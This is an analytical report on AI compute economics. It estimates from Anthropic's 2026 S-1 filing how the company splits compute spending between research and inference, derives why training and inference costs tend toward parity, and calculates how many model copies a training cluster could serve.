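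Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before a share sale, later made a check possible. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. The annual accounts are audited, but the 2026 figures are not.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for 2025 comes to about $7.3 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives an expense of $4.381 billion for the first nine months. It also gives revenue of $2.545 billion for those months and $4.585 billion for the year, which leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that fourth-quarter revenue was 0.69 times the compute expense, so the expense for that quarter was about $2.96 billion.

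The press figures for training and inference add up to $6.8 billion, or 93% of that total, which is close for figures reported before the year had ended. The ratio for 2025 was 1.7 if the missing $500 million was all R&D compute, and 1.3 if it was all inference. Some of it may have been neither, because "infrastructure" can also cover data storage and office software.

The agreement is stronger evidence for the total than for the split between training and inference. Epoch estimated inference costs by assuming that all of Anthropic's direct costs of sales were for computing. Those costs usually also include customer support and payment fees, which would make the estimate too high. It would be too low if Anthropic recorded computing for free users elsewhere.

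### Compute and revenue by quarter

The filing also shows how fast both sides of the business have grown. Some of the compute figures below are calculated from ratios and growth rates in press coverage, so their last digits are approximate.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue / compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | 0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | 0.57 |
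| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | 0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | $2.96 billion | 0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 1.72 |

The first row uses a calculation from Parekh's *AI* (2026) that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) also gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and describes compute as the company's largest operating expense.

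The figure of 2.08 covers only the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half, which makes the half-year figure 1.82.

Anthropic calls this measure compute efficiency. It doesn't show how the company divides its compute between research and customers, because the denominator includes both. A company could raise it by cutting research, serving tokens more cheaply or charging more. Sacra points out that it is also not a gross margin. Treating the whole $8.945 billion as the cost of serving customers would give a margin of 45% for the half-year, far below the true figure.

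### A research bill larger than the compute bill

Two figures for the first half of 2026 seem to give the split directly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the tokens Anthropic served to customers and $9.7 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a ratio of 4.0.

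That cannot be right, because the two figures add up to $12.1 billion, while compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in total. The research figure alone exceeds that total. The total is sound, since it matches both Sacra's nine-month figure and the quarterly figures.

The $9.7 billion is most likely everything Anthropic spent on research and development, including researchers' pay, and Kahn's article probably labeled the total with the name of its largest component. The cost of revenue needs no such correction. It is 15% of revenue, which leaves a gross margin of 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

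If the cost of revenue was all compute, at most $6.5 billion of compute spending is left for research, so at least $3.2 billion of the research line must have gone on something else. Anthropic had other costs on that scale. Its adjusted operating income for the half was $1.62 billion, while *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives an operating loss of $693 million under standard accounting. The $2.3 billion difference is mostly share-based pay, and it excludes cash salaries.

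### How far the totals limit the ratio

Adding the operating loss to revenue gives total operating expenses of $17.0 billion for the half-year. The known figures are now the totals along the edges of a table, with the entries inside it still missing.

| First half of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | ? | ? | $2.4 billion |
| Research and development | ? | ? | $9.7 billion |
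| Sales, marketing and administration | ? | ? | $4.9 billion |
| Total | $8.9 billion | $8.0 billion | $17.0 billion |

Arithmetic alone does little to determine the split. Costs other than compute came to $8.0 billion, so at least $1.7 billion of the research line must be compute. That minimum would require the sales and administration lines to consist entirely of inference, with no pay, and would give a ratio of 0.2. At the other extreme, if the cost of revenue contained no compute, the ratio would have no upper limit. Neither case is realistic, so the useful range depends on two assumptions.

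It is unclear how much of the cost of revenue is compute. Kahn describes all of it as the cost of serving tokens, but it may also include support staff and payment fees. The reported figures also do not show where Anthropic records the cost of computing for free users. It could be in marketing, as Sevilla and colleagues suspected was the case at OpenAI, or in research.

| Assumption | Inference | R&D compute | Ratio |
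|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the cost of revenue is not compute, and free use costs nothing | $1.9 billion | $7.0 billion | 3.7 |
| All of the cost of revenue is inference, and free use costs nothing | $2.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 2.7 |
| Free use costs half as much as paid use | $3.6 billion | $5.3 billion | 1.5 |
| Free use costs as much as paid use | $4.8 billion | $4.1 billion | 0.9 |

The last row is a poor model for Anthropic. It resembles OpenAI in 2025, when free users accounted for nearly half of the reported inference bill. Anthropic has far fewer free users than ChatGPT, and about 80% of its revenue in the half-year came from businesses that pay by consumption. Inference would have cost as much as R&D compute only if free use had cost $2.1 billion, almost as much as serving every paying customer. A ratio between 1.5 and 3.7 is more plausible, and I would put it nearer the middle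 than either end.

 

Before the filing, outsiders would probably have put the ratio lower. According to DeLong's summary, SemiAnalysis assumed a gross margin above 70% for Anthropic in its forecast. The reported 85% is consistent with that, but an analyst who used exactly 70% would have put the cost of serving customers at $4.9 billion, twice the reported amount, and the ratio at 0.8. Anthropic would then have appeared to spend more on inference than on research, when the reported margin implies the opposite.

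Anthropic's own use of Claude further complicates the count. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude. Writing that code takes inference, but it counts as R&D compute when the purpose is to develop the next model. A ratio based on how Anthropic's chips divide their time between training and generating tokens would therefore be lower than any in the table.

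### More customers, but a higher ratio

Kahn also reports that the cost of revenue rose 135% from the first half of 2025, so it was about $1.0 billion in that period, when total compute was $2.3 billion. If the cost of revenue was all inference and included all the inference, the ratio was 1.3, about half the 2.7 that the same assumptions give a year later.

The direction of the change is more certain than either number. Total compute grew 3.8 times while the cost of revenue grew only 2.35 times, so the compute that Anthropic left out of cost of revenue must have grown faster than the compute it included. Free use could explain this only if it had grown enormously. A change in how Anthropic allocates chips between the two categories could also explain it, though nothing in the reported figures suggests such a change.

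The opposite happened at OpenAI, where inference caught up with R&D compute between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's result also limits what the comparison with MiniMax and Z.ai can explain, because having more customers lowers the ratio only through the cost of serving them. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in the year, but its cost of revenue fell from 88% of revenue to 15%, so each extra dollar of sales brought very little extra inference spending. The new revenue paid for more research compute instead.

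### Expensive chips in the third quarter

Compute cost Anthropic $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 77% more than in the second, while revenue rose 47%. Compute rose from 48% of revenue to 58%, the figure in Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion, which leaves $7.7 billion for everything other than compute, including a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations with company shares.

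About half of the compute expense, $5.0 billion, was for capacity that Anthropic rented under short-term commitments. According to the amended filing, which doesn't give the price, this capacity cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. The remaining $4.9 billion is less than the total compute expense for the second quarter, so some of that quarter's compute was probably short-term as well.

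The extra cost of short-term capacity could explain the entire fall in compute efficiency. If that capacity cost twice the long-term price, the same chips would have cost $2.5 billion under long contracts, total compute would have cost $7.4 billion, and revenue would have been 2.3 times that. Price cuts also lowered efficiency. According to Nolan, reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Both effects can occur without any shift in compute between research and serving customers.

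The annual spending ratio is harder to estimate for this quarter than for the first half. If the cost of revenue stayed at 15% of revenue, inference cost $2.5 billion and the ratio was 2.9. If Anthropic rented all the short-term capacity to serve customers, inference cost at least $5.0 billion and the ratio was below one. The same chips doing the same work could produce either ratio, depending on which jobs the accountants charge at the higher price.

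Forlini describes software at Anthropic that distributes work among chips from several suppliers. With such software, a job may run on an expensive chip only because of how work was scheduled, so it makes more sense to charge research and inference the same average price for computing. The ratio then depends only on how much computing each used, which the third-quarter figures do not include.

### Figures that would settle the split

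Token counts would be the most useful additional disclosure. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) notes that the filing gives neither the number of tokens Anthropic processed for customers nor the cost of processing them. An analyst could multiply a token count by an independent estimate of serving cost per token and compare the result with the cost of revenue. A separate count for free users would remove the largest uncertainty in the range above.

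Strauss and O'Reilly propose modeling such disclosure on the rules for American oil and gas producers, which must report how much they produce, the average price they receive and their average cost of production, all under common definitions. AI companies would first need a common definition of a token, since one company's tokenizer may split the same text into more pieces than another's.

The filing also omits how much of Anthropic's contracted capacity suppliers have delivered and how much is in use. Anthropic usually signs for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays for it whether or not there is demand, so the compute expense may include idle chips. Subtracting inference from the total, as the range above does, counts any idle capacity as R&D compute and overstates the ratio. Anthropic was renting extra chips at high prices in the third quarter, so it probably had little idle capacity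 then. Idle capacity could grow, because $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, an average of $17.5 billion a quarter, or 1.8 times the third-quarter expense.

Anthropic's payments to individual cloud companies are also missing. More than 40% of its revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply it with computing power. Without a breakdown by company, outsiders can't separate what Anthropic pays for chips from any fees it pays for finding customers.

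Future filings may be harder to compare with this one. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and accounts for these leases more like equipment purchases, spreading the cost over time. Forlini puts the rent for the company's new dedicated sites at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. If Anthropic records that interest as a financing cost, it will not appear in operating expenses, and reported compute spending will understate the cost of the chips. This would not affect the ratio of research to inference spending if both moved to leased equipment at the same rate, but the reported ratio would shift if Anthropic leased equipment mainly for one of them, even if it used its chips the same way as before.

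## Why training and inference spending might be expected to match

At OpenAI and Anthropic, estimated spending on R&D compute has stayed between about one and four times spending on inference. Inference spending depends on demand, so it could easily be a hundred times training spending, or a hundredth. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* suggests that the two are close because a developer can usually replace some of one kind of computation with the other, and the cheapest combination tends to have comparable amounts of both.

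The article begins with a rough check on OpenAI. In early 2024 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave a figure for its output that Epoch took to mean 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. Training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so this was equivalent to serving 30 trillion tokens. The ratio of training to inference compute was therefore about 0.8.

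However, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Generating About 100 Billion Words Per Day* reports that Altman's post counted words. A hundred billion words is about 133 billion tokens, which lowers the ratio to 0.6. The figure also leaves out prompts. On the day for which DeepSeek published figures, its servers processed 1.6 uncached input tokens for every output token. With the same mix of input and output, OpenAI would have processed 126 trillion tokens a year, for a ratio of 0.24.

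For Google, the check puts inference compute far above training compute. The company has reported processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* describes that total as a measure of computing effort more than of real use. A year at that rate would take about 160 times as much compute as training on 33 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, if every token went through a model of the same size. Many of Google's tokens may go through much smaller models, so the gap could be far narrower. Epoch itself calls the check naive and bases its argument for similar spending on the tradeoff between training and inference.

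### Swapping one for the other

A developer can train a model for longer so that a smaller model gives equally good answers, or so that the model needs fewer words to reach them. It can also get answers of the same quality by spending less on training and letting a weaker model attempt each question several times. Villalobos and Atkinson's review for Epoch AI compares both kinds of technique.

Overtraining and pruning move cost from inference to training. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the best model for a fixed training budget uses about 20 training tokens per parameter, a rule named after their Chinchilla model. A developer that overtrains uses more tokens per parameter than this, paying more for training to get a smaller model of the same quality. Pruning deletes the weights closest to zero and retrains the rest, usually over many rounds.

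Tree search and repeated sampling shift spending from training to inference. A game-playing program can make up for a weaker network by examining more continuations before each move. A language model can generate many answers, and a filter or automatic test then picks one.

| Technique | Tested on | Change in training compute | Opposite change in inference compute | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
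| Overtraining | Language models | 16 times | 5 times | 0.6 |
| Pruning | Image models | 5 times | 10 times | 1.4 |
| Tree search | The board game Hex | 10 times | 15 times | 1.2 |
| Repeated sampling, few answers submitted | Programming problems | 10 times | 28 times | 1.5 |
| Repeated sampling, every answer tested | Programming problems | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 2.0 |

The exchange rate is the number of factors of ten in inference that a tenfold increase in training replaces. The Hex figure comes from Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, who trained about 200 models to play the game. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended that work, and found a rate of 1.6 for weak players and 0.7 for near-perfect players. They have little confidence in the last row, which extrapolates well beyond the data. They also had too little data to estimate a rate for step-by-step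 written reasoning, which today's reasoning models rely on.

### The cheapest split

Let T be the training compute, i the compute per query and N the number of queries that the model will answer. Suppose quality depends on T^a × i^b, where a and b measure how strongly each kind of compute improves the answers. The exchange rate in the table is then a/b. The developer wants to minimise

T + N × i

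while keeping T^a × i^b constant. If it raises T by 1%, the quality term goes up by a%, so it can cut i by about (a/b)% and be back where it started. This adds 1% of T to the bill and takes off (a/b)% of N × i. The developer should keep going while the saving is larger than the cost, and the bill is lowest when they are equal:

T / (N × i) = a/b

Calculus gives the same result. At constant quality, i = k × T^(−a/b) for some constant k, so the bill is T + N × k × T^(−a/b). Its derivative, 1 − (a/b) × N × i / T, is zero at the same point, and the second derivative is positive, so the point is a minimum.

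When the exchange is even, a equals b and the two costs match. At the rates in the table, training's share of the total cost, a/(a + b), ranges from 37% to 67%. The number of queries, N, does not affect the ratio. If N grows a hundredfold and the exchange is even, the developer should use ten times as much training compute and cut the cost of each query to a tenth, so training and inference both cost ten times as much as before.

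The invented model, for example, cost $10 million to train and $30 million to serve. If the exchange is even, the product of the two costs, in millions of dollars, stays at 300, so the total is lowest when each is √300, or $17.3 million. The company would use 73% more compute for training, each query would cost 42% less, and the total would fall from $40 million to $34.6 million.

The saving is much larger when spending starts out very uneven. In Epoch's example, a company that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference can switch to 10 of each and cut its total by 80%. Near the minimum total, there is little to save. With an even exchange, a company spends 6% more than necessary if one side is twice the other, 15% more at a ratio of three, and 74% more at a ratio of ten. Cost pressure can therefore explain why neither side is a hundred times the other, but it is too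 weak to explain a ratio of one rather than three.

The rule can apply to money or to FLOP, but not to both at once if training and inference FLOP differ in price. If lower utilisation makes an inference FLOP four times as expensive as a training FLOP, a company that splits its spending evenly will use four times as many FLOP for training as for inference.

### How far the exchange stretches

The derivation treats the exchange rate as constant, but each technique works only over a limited range. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of automation, accounts for this. It cites Villalobos and Atkinson, who put the limit at one or two orders of magnitude per technique and expect combinations to reach two or three. Combining techniques that work in the same way, such as overtraining and pruning, which both shrink the model, probably adds little.

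Trading training compute against inference compute can close a large gap between them even over a limited range, because one rises as the other falls. If a tenfold increase in the smaller allows a tenfold decrease in the larger, a hundredfold gap closes. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) cites an estimate that serving a language model at the request rate of a search engine would take 1,386 times the energy of training GPT-3. Closing that gap would take a factor of 37 on each side, more than most single techniques allow.

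*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates the best split for overtraining without assuming a constant exchange rate. It uses DeepMind's fitted formula for model quality to find the model size and amount of training text that minimise training plus inference compute. For a developer that wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens in inference, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28% of the total compute. Those figures imply that the original model would have trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens, so the change raises the ratio of training to inference compute from about 0.5 to 1.4. In the paper's other main example, replacing a 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one saves 17% and raises the ratio from 0.9 to 2.0.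 Both new ratios are within a factor of two of parity.

Overtraining can't help a model with few users, because the Chinchilla rule already gives the cheapest training for a given quality. But the inference volume at which overtraining starts to save compute overall is low by current standards. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) compared models trained with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters with the Pythia family, whose smaller models were trained on more text. Most of the Cerebras models gave better results for the total compute until each model had processed roughly 200 billion inference tokens, which is one day's traffic for the hypothetical company.

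Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that more text kept helping, though less than predicted by formulas fitted to models with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was already trained on more than 600 tokens per active parameter, so a further cut in its inference cost would probably require more extra training than the first cut did.

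Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, combined overtraining with repeated sampling. They fixed the inference budget, so that a model half the size could make twice as many attempts, and fitted their formulas to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. The best choice under these formulas was a much smaller model than the Chinchilla rule recommends, trained on far more text. Models they trained this way outperformed Chinchilla-style ones. They counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct, which suits only tasks where answers are easy to check. They also set separate budgets for training and inference, so their results don't show how to divide spending between the two.

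The exchange is least reliable on hard problems. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, gave a Google model competition mathematics questions and compared two ways of spending the same extra compute. One was to train a model about 14 times larger, and the other was to let the small model search for longer or revise its answers. A model M times larger costs M times as much both to train and to run. Keeping the small model instead frees enough compute to multiply its inference by

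M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

where R is the number of inference tokens per training token. For M = 14, the small model gets 258 times its normal inference when R is 0.16, but only 16 times when R is 22. Extra inference generally won on easier questions and when R was low. On the hardest questions it did very little, and the larger model was the better use of compute. In the terms of the derivation, b is close to zero for such questions, so a developer that cares mainly about them should spend far more on training than on inference.

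### Why doubling compute can more than double output

A company has to train a model only once to run any number of copies. Epoch AI has combined this fact with the exchange to estimate how output grows with compute. For a given model, twice as many copies produce twice as much, so output is proportional to total inference compute, I. If one factor of ten in training also replaces c factors of ten in inference, output must take the form

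Output ∝ I × T^c

Here c is the exchange rate a/b. A fixed budget again produces the most output when T/I = c.

Doubling both T and I multiplies output by 2 × 2^c, which is four when the exchange is even. In Epoch's example, a company starts with 10²⁶ FLOP each for training and inference. Doubling the training compute halves the inference compute needed for the same output. If the company also doubles its inference compute to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it has four times what it needs for the old output. At the rates in the table, doubling both would multiply output by three to eight.

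This calculation leaves out the fall in prices that a large increase in output would probably cause. It does not require the exchange to hold over an unlimited range, because a company that expands training and inference together keeps the same ratio between them. The gains cannot continue forever, because with an even exchange each doubling of training compute halves the inference compute needed per unit of output, and no model can produce an original token with less than about one FLOP. More training may stop improving performance on the task long before that limit. While the gains last, they favour large companies, since a rival with half the compute would produce less than half as much. Epoch also describes a simplified economy in which AI systems make chips and every new chip goes back into AI. Growth in this economy speeds up because more chips mean both more workers and better ones.

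### Applying the rule to a whole company

The derivation concerns the training and use of one model, but company accounts report all R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimate for Epoch AI that final training runs make up between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute, so the ratio depends heavily on which of the two is counted as training. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost between 0.13 and 0.27 times as much as its inference, depending on which inference figure is right, although its total R&D compute probably cost more than inference. Similarly, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel*, a 2026 interview, the founder of SemiAnalysis divides the leading developers' compute into 50% for research, 10% for developing the models they release and 40% for inference. The ratio of training to inference is then 1.5 if research is included and 0.25 if it is not.

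Researchers measured the exchange rates on individual models, so the lower figure fits the theory better. It suggests that companies train their models less than an even exchange would justify. They may have good reason to, if their models are already so overtrained that another order of magnitude in training would save only a quarter of an order of magnitude in inference. One could also argue for the higher figure, since research makes later models better and cheaper to run. But nobody has measured how much inference a dollar of research saves, so the theory makes no definite prediction for R&D compute as a whole.

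Developers also have to choose a model's size before they know how many people will use it, as Sardana and colleagues acknowledge. If the exchange is even and demand is four times what a company trained for, its ratio will be a quarter instead of one, and it will spend 25% more than if it had forecast demand correctly. If demand is a quarter of the forecast, the ratio will be four and the company will again overspend by 25%. Forecasts can easily be this wrong in an industry where sales can grow tenfold in a year.

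Anthropic's Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that developers commit to computing capacity a year or two ahead, and that demand then determines how they divide it. In his illustration, which does not use Anthropic's figures, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to earn $150 billion from customers. If demand is lower than expected, more of the capacity goes to research and the company may lose money. If demand is higher, profits rise and less capacity is left for research. A company's ratio of training to inference spending in a given year may therefore reflect its forecasting errors as much as its plans.

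Amodei gave another reason to expect comparable spending. Returns to research grow with the logarithm of what a company spends, and going from 50% of the budget to 70% buys a model only 1.4 times as large. At some point the money is more useful elsewhere, which rules out shares like 5% or 95% but doesn't imply exactly half. Patel still expects research's share to grow. By his estimate, compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and brings in $30 million to $40 million when the leading developers use it to serve customers. He thinks they will put the profit into training instead of paying it out, and that inference will fall below 40% of their compute. The derivation can't settle this disagreement because it minimises the cost of reaching a fixed quality and doesn't determine what quality a company should aim for.

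Growth also raises the annual ratio, as it did at OpenAI, because research mostly serves later users. In Amodei's round-number example, a model costs $1 billion to train in one year and $1 billion to run in the next, when the company is already spending $10 billion to train its successor. The first model's ratio is one, but the company's ratio for the second year is ten. The effect is smaller if models reach customers sooner. When inference spending grows fourfold in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, a four-month delay between training and use raises the annual ratio by a factor of 1.6, while a full year's delay raises it by a factor of four.

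### Energy use before ChatGPT

Before large language models had many users, a few technology companies measured or estimated how much of their machine learning went on inference.

| Source of the figure | What it covers | Inference share | Training / inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Amazon, 2019 | AI computing demand | 80% or more | 0.25 or less |
| Google, 2019–2021 | Machine-learning energy | 60% | 0.67 |
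| Facebook, 2022 | Machine-learning power | 70% | 0.43 |

Google's figure has the clearest method. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, added up the energy that Google's AI chips used during one week of April in each of three years. The total included research, development and testing, as well as inference on ordinary processors. Inference used about three fifths of the energy in all three years. The true share may have been slightly lower, because some of the software counted as inference on ordinary processors also had other uses.

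Villalobos and Atkinson cite this measurement as evidence that lifetime inference often greatly exceeds training, but it is weak support. An inference share of 60% makes inference only 1.5 times as large as training, and the figure covers all of Google's models over three separate weeks, not one model over its life.

*The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports the Facebook figures as 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. They cover many applications, including the systems that recommend content to users. The 2019 estimates appear in *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022), which gives no breakdown of what they include. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) uses a hypothetical split of 10% for training and 90% for serving to show that doubling the energy for training would still reduce the total if it cut serving energy by 20%, since 20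 + 72 is less than 100. Epoch's argument depends on the same tradeoff between training and inference.

The measured shares for Google and Facebook fit the prediction that neither training nor inference spending should be more than ten times the other. They are only a rough test, because they measure energy use, which leaves out the price of the chips, and most of the models were very different from today's. They also don't show how the split will change. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* cites a projection by Schneider Electric, an energy-management company, that inference will make up 85% of the AI computing load by 2028. Patel expects the opposite trend at the leading developers. Both could be right, because most AI chips still belong to or serve other companies, many of which run models without training any.

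## Calculating how many copies the training compute could run

The number of copies of a model that its training chips could run at once follows from the two rules for counting FLOP.

### The formula

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N × D FLOP, and processing one token afterward takes 2 × N. Dividing one by the other shows that the compute for the run could have processed 3D tokens. If the run lasted t seconds, the same chips can process 3D/t tokens a second. If each copy works at r tokens a second, then:

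Copy count = 3D / (t × r)

The forum essay *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* derives the same expression, but writes the number of training tokens as a multiple of the number of parameters.

If a training run processes 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the same hardware could then process 5.8 million tokens a second when running the model. That is enough for 580,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each, or 116,000 at 50. Ten tokens a second is about human reading speed, which Erdil describes as the old benchmark for acceptable model speed. Commercial services are now faster. In spot checks in May 2026, Epoch AI measured 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

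The number of copies doesn't depend on the model's size if the training text and training time stay the same. A model ten times larger needs ten times as many chips to train, but each copy also needs ten times as much computing to run. If the company can't get more chips, the training time t rises tenfold instead, and the number of copies falls to a tenth.

The formula assumes that training uses 6 FLOP per parameter for every token. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes practice answers, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter for every token, and then trains on some of them, which takes another 6. For a run with a lot of reinforcement learning, dividing the total training FLOP by 2 × N × t × r is safer.

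Reinforcement learning already runs many copies of a model during training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained its open-weight model Beam with reinforcement learning on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, and the model made more than 100 million practice attempts in four weeks. That is about 41 new attempts a second. If the average attempt lasted half an hour, about 74,000 were in progress at any moment.

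### Correcting for utilisation and reading

If utilisation is 40% in training but only 10% in writing tokens, the count falls fourfold, to 145,000 copies at 10 tokens a second or 29,000 at 50. Measured values vary a good deal on both sides:

| System | Job | Chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Training | H800 | 39% |
| EngGPT2 | Training | A100 | 21% |
| Beam | Training | B300 | 18% |
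| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, DeepSeek's servers | Writing | H800 | 14% |
| DeepSeek, on rented servers | Writing | H100 | 21% |

The figure for training V3 comes from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which counts some attention work that the rule of 6 leaves out; the rule of 6 gives 35%. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a peak of 31% as well as the average of 21%, and Beam's utilisation was 21% when training ran steadily. The two figures for writing come from applying the rule of 2 to measured output. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives DeepSeek's output as 14,800 tokens a second per eight-chip server, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives 22,300 for its own set-up.

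A fourfold correction is therefore on the high side. DeepSeek's own figures give a factor of 2.5, and a developer that trained at 20% and wrote at 14% would lose only 30% of the count. But copies also have to read. The formula counts every token that passes through the model, whereas r usually means the speed at which a copy writes. The full correction is:

Copy count = 3D / (t × r) × (inference utilisation / training utilisation) × (tokens written / tokens processed)

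Here, inference utilisation covers reading and writing together.

DeepSeek's figures allow a test of this because the company trained and served V3 on the same type of chip. Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, or 3.2 million a second. The uncorrected formula triples that to 9.5 million and divides it by the speed each user received, which was 20 to 22 tokens a second according to Analytics Vidhya. The result is about 450,000 copies.

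The actual number was much lower. On the day that DeepSeek AI Insights describes, an average of 1,814 chips generated 168 billion tokens, or 1.9 million a second. At 21 tokens a second per copy, that is about 93,000 copies running at once. At the same rate, the full training cluster of 2,048 chips would have run about 105,000 copies, less than a quarter of the formula's figure.

Lower utilisation accounts for a factor of 1.7 of the difference. Each chip's training speed implied that it could process 4,600 tokens a second when serving, but it processed 2,800, not counting cached input. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from reading input, because only 168 billion of the 434 billion tokens processed were output.

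A newer chip raises the copy count for a given training run only if it speeds up serving more than training. vLLM (2026), which develops serving software, measured 2,816 output tokens a second per GB300 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a model similar to V3, with 2,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. That is 2.6 times what DeepSeek got from each H800 on the day above. But the GB300's peak 16-bit speed is also about 2.5 times the H800's, so it could train faster by a similar factor, and the copy count would then stay about the same.

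### Why fast copies are so expensive

The formula implies that doubling the speed of each copy halves the number of copies. On real servers the number can fall much further.

SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* gives the throughput of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, measured in May 2026 at different speeds per user. Each request had 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, so a ninth of the tokens were output. If a company had trained the same model on 2,500 GB300s at 20% of their peak 16-bit performance, training on 33 trillion tokens would have taken 90 days.

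| Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second per chip, input and output | Copies per chip | Copies on 2,500 chips | Uncorrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9,401 | 52 | 131,000 | 637,000 |
| 27 | 6,182 | 25 | 64,000 | 472,000 |
| 36 | 2,036 | 6 | 16,000 | 354,000 |
| 50 | 941 | 2 | 5,200 | 255,000 |

At 20 tokens a second per user, the cluster processes 23.5 million tokens a second in total, almost twice the 12.7 million that the formula predicts. Serving this model uses 4-bit arithmetic, which a GB300 runs at six times its 16-bit peak speed. The number of copies is lower than the formula's only because the copies read eight tokens for each one they write. At 50 tokens a second per user, the chips handle far fewer users at a time, and total throughput is a tenth as high.

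Communication between chips also limits how fast each copy can run. In a mixture-of-experts model spread over many chips, each token has to travel between them at every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the network between DeepSeek's servers would cap V3 at 67 tokens a second, even under ideal conditions. The faster connections inside a GB200 rack would raise the theoretical cap to about 1,200 tokens a second.

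Better software has already made the last row of the table out of date. The tests behind it used no speculative decoding. By August, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* listed 2,742 tokens a second per chip at 75 tokens a second per user, on a chip with less memory than the GB300. That is four copies per chip, twice as many as in the table and at a higher speed. The number then drops to two copies per chip at 100 tokens a second, and at 200 a single copy needs almost nine chips. Doubling the speed from 100 to 200 therefore costs a factor of 18. (The same page lists a lower throughput at 50 than at 75. This must reflect the software used in each test, because a server that can give its users 75 tokens a second can also serve users who need only 50.)

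Shan and colleagues found that, at 50 tokens a second per user, software improvements alone raised the output of B200s running this model by a factor of 1.7 in six weeks.

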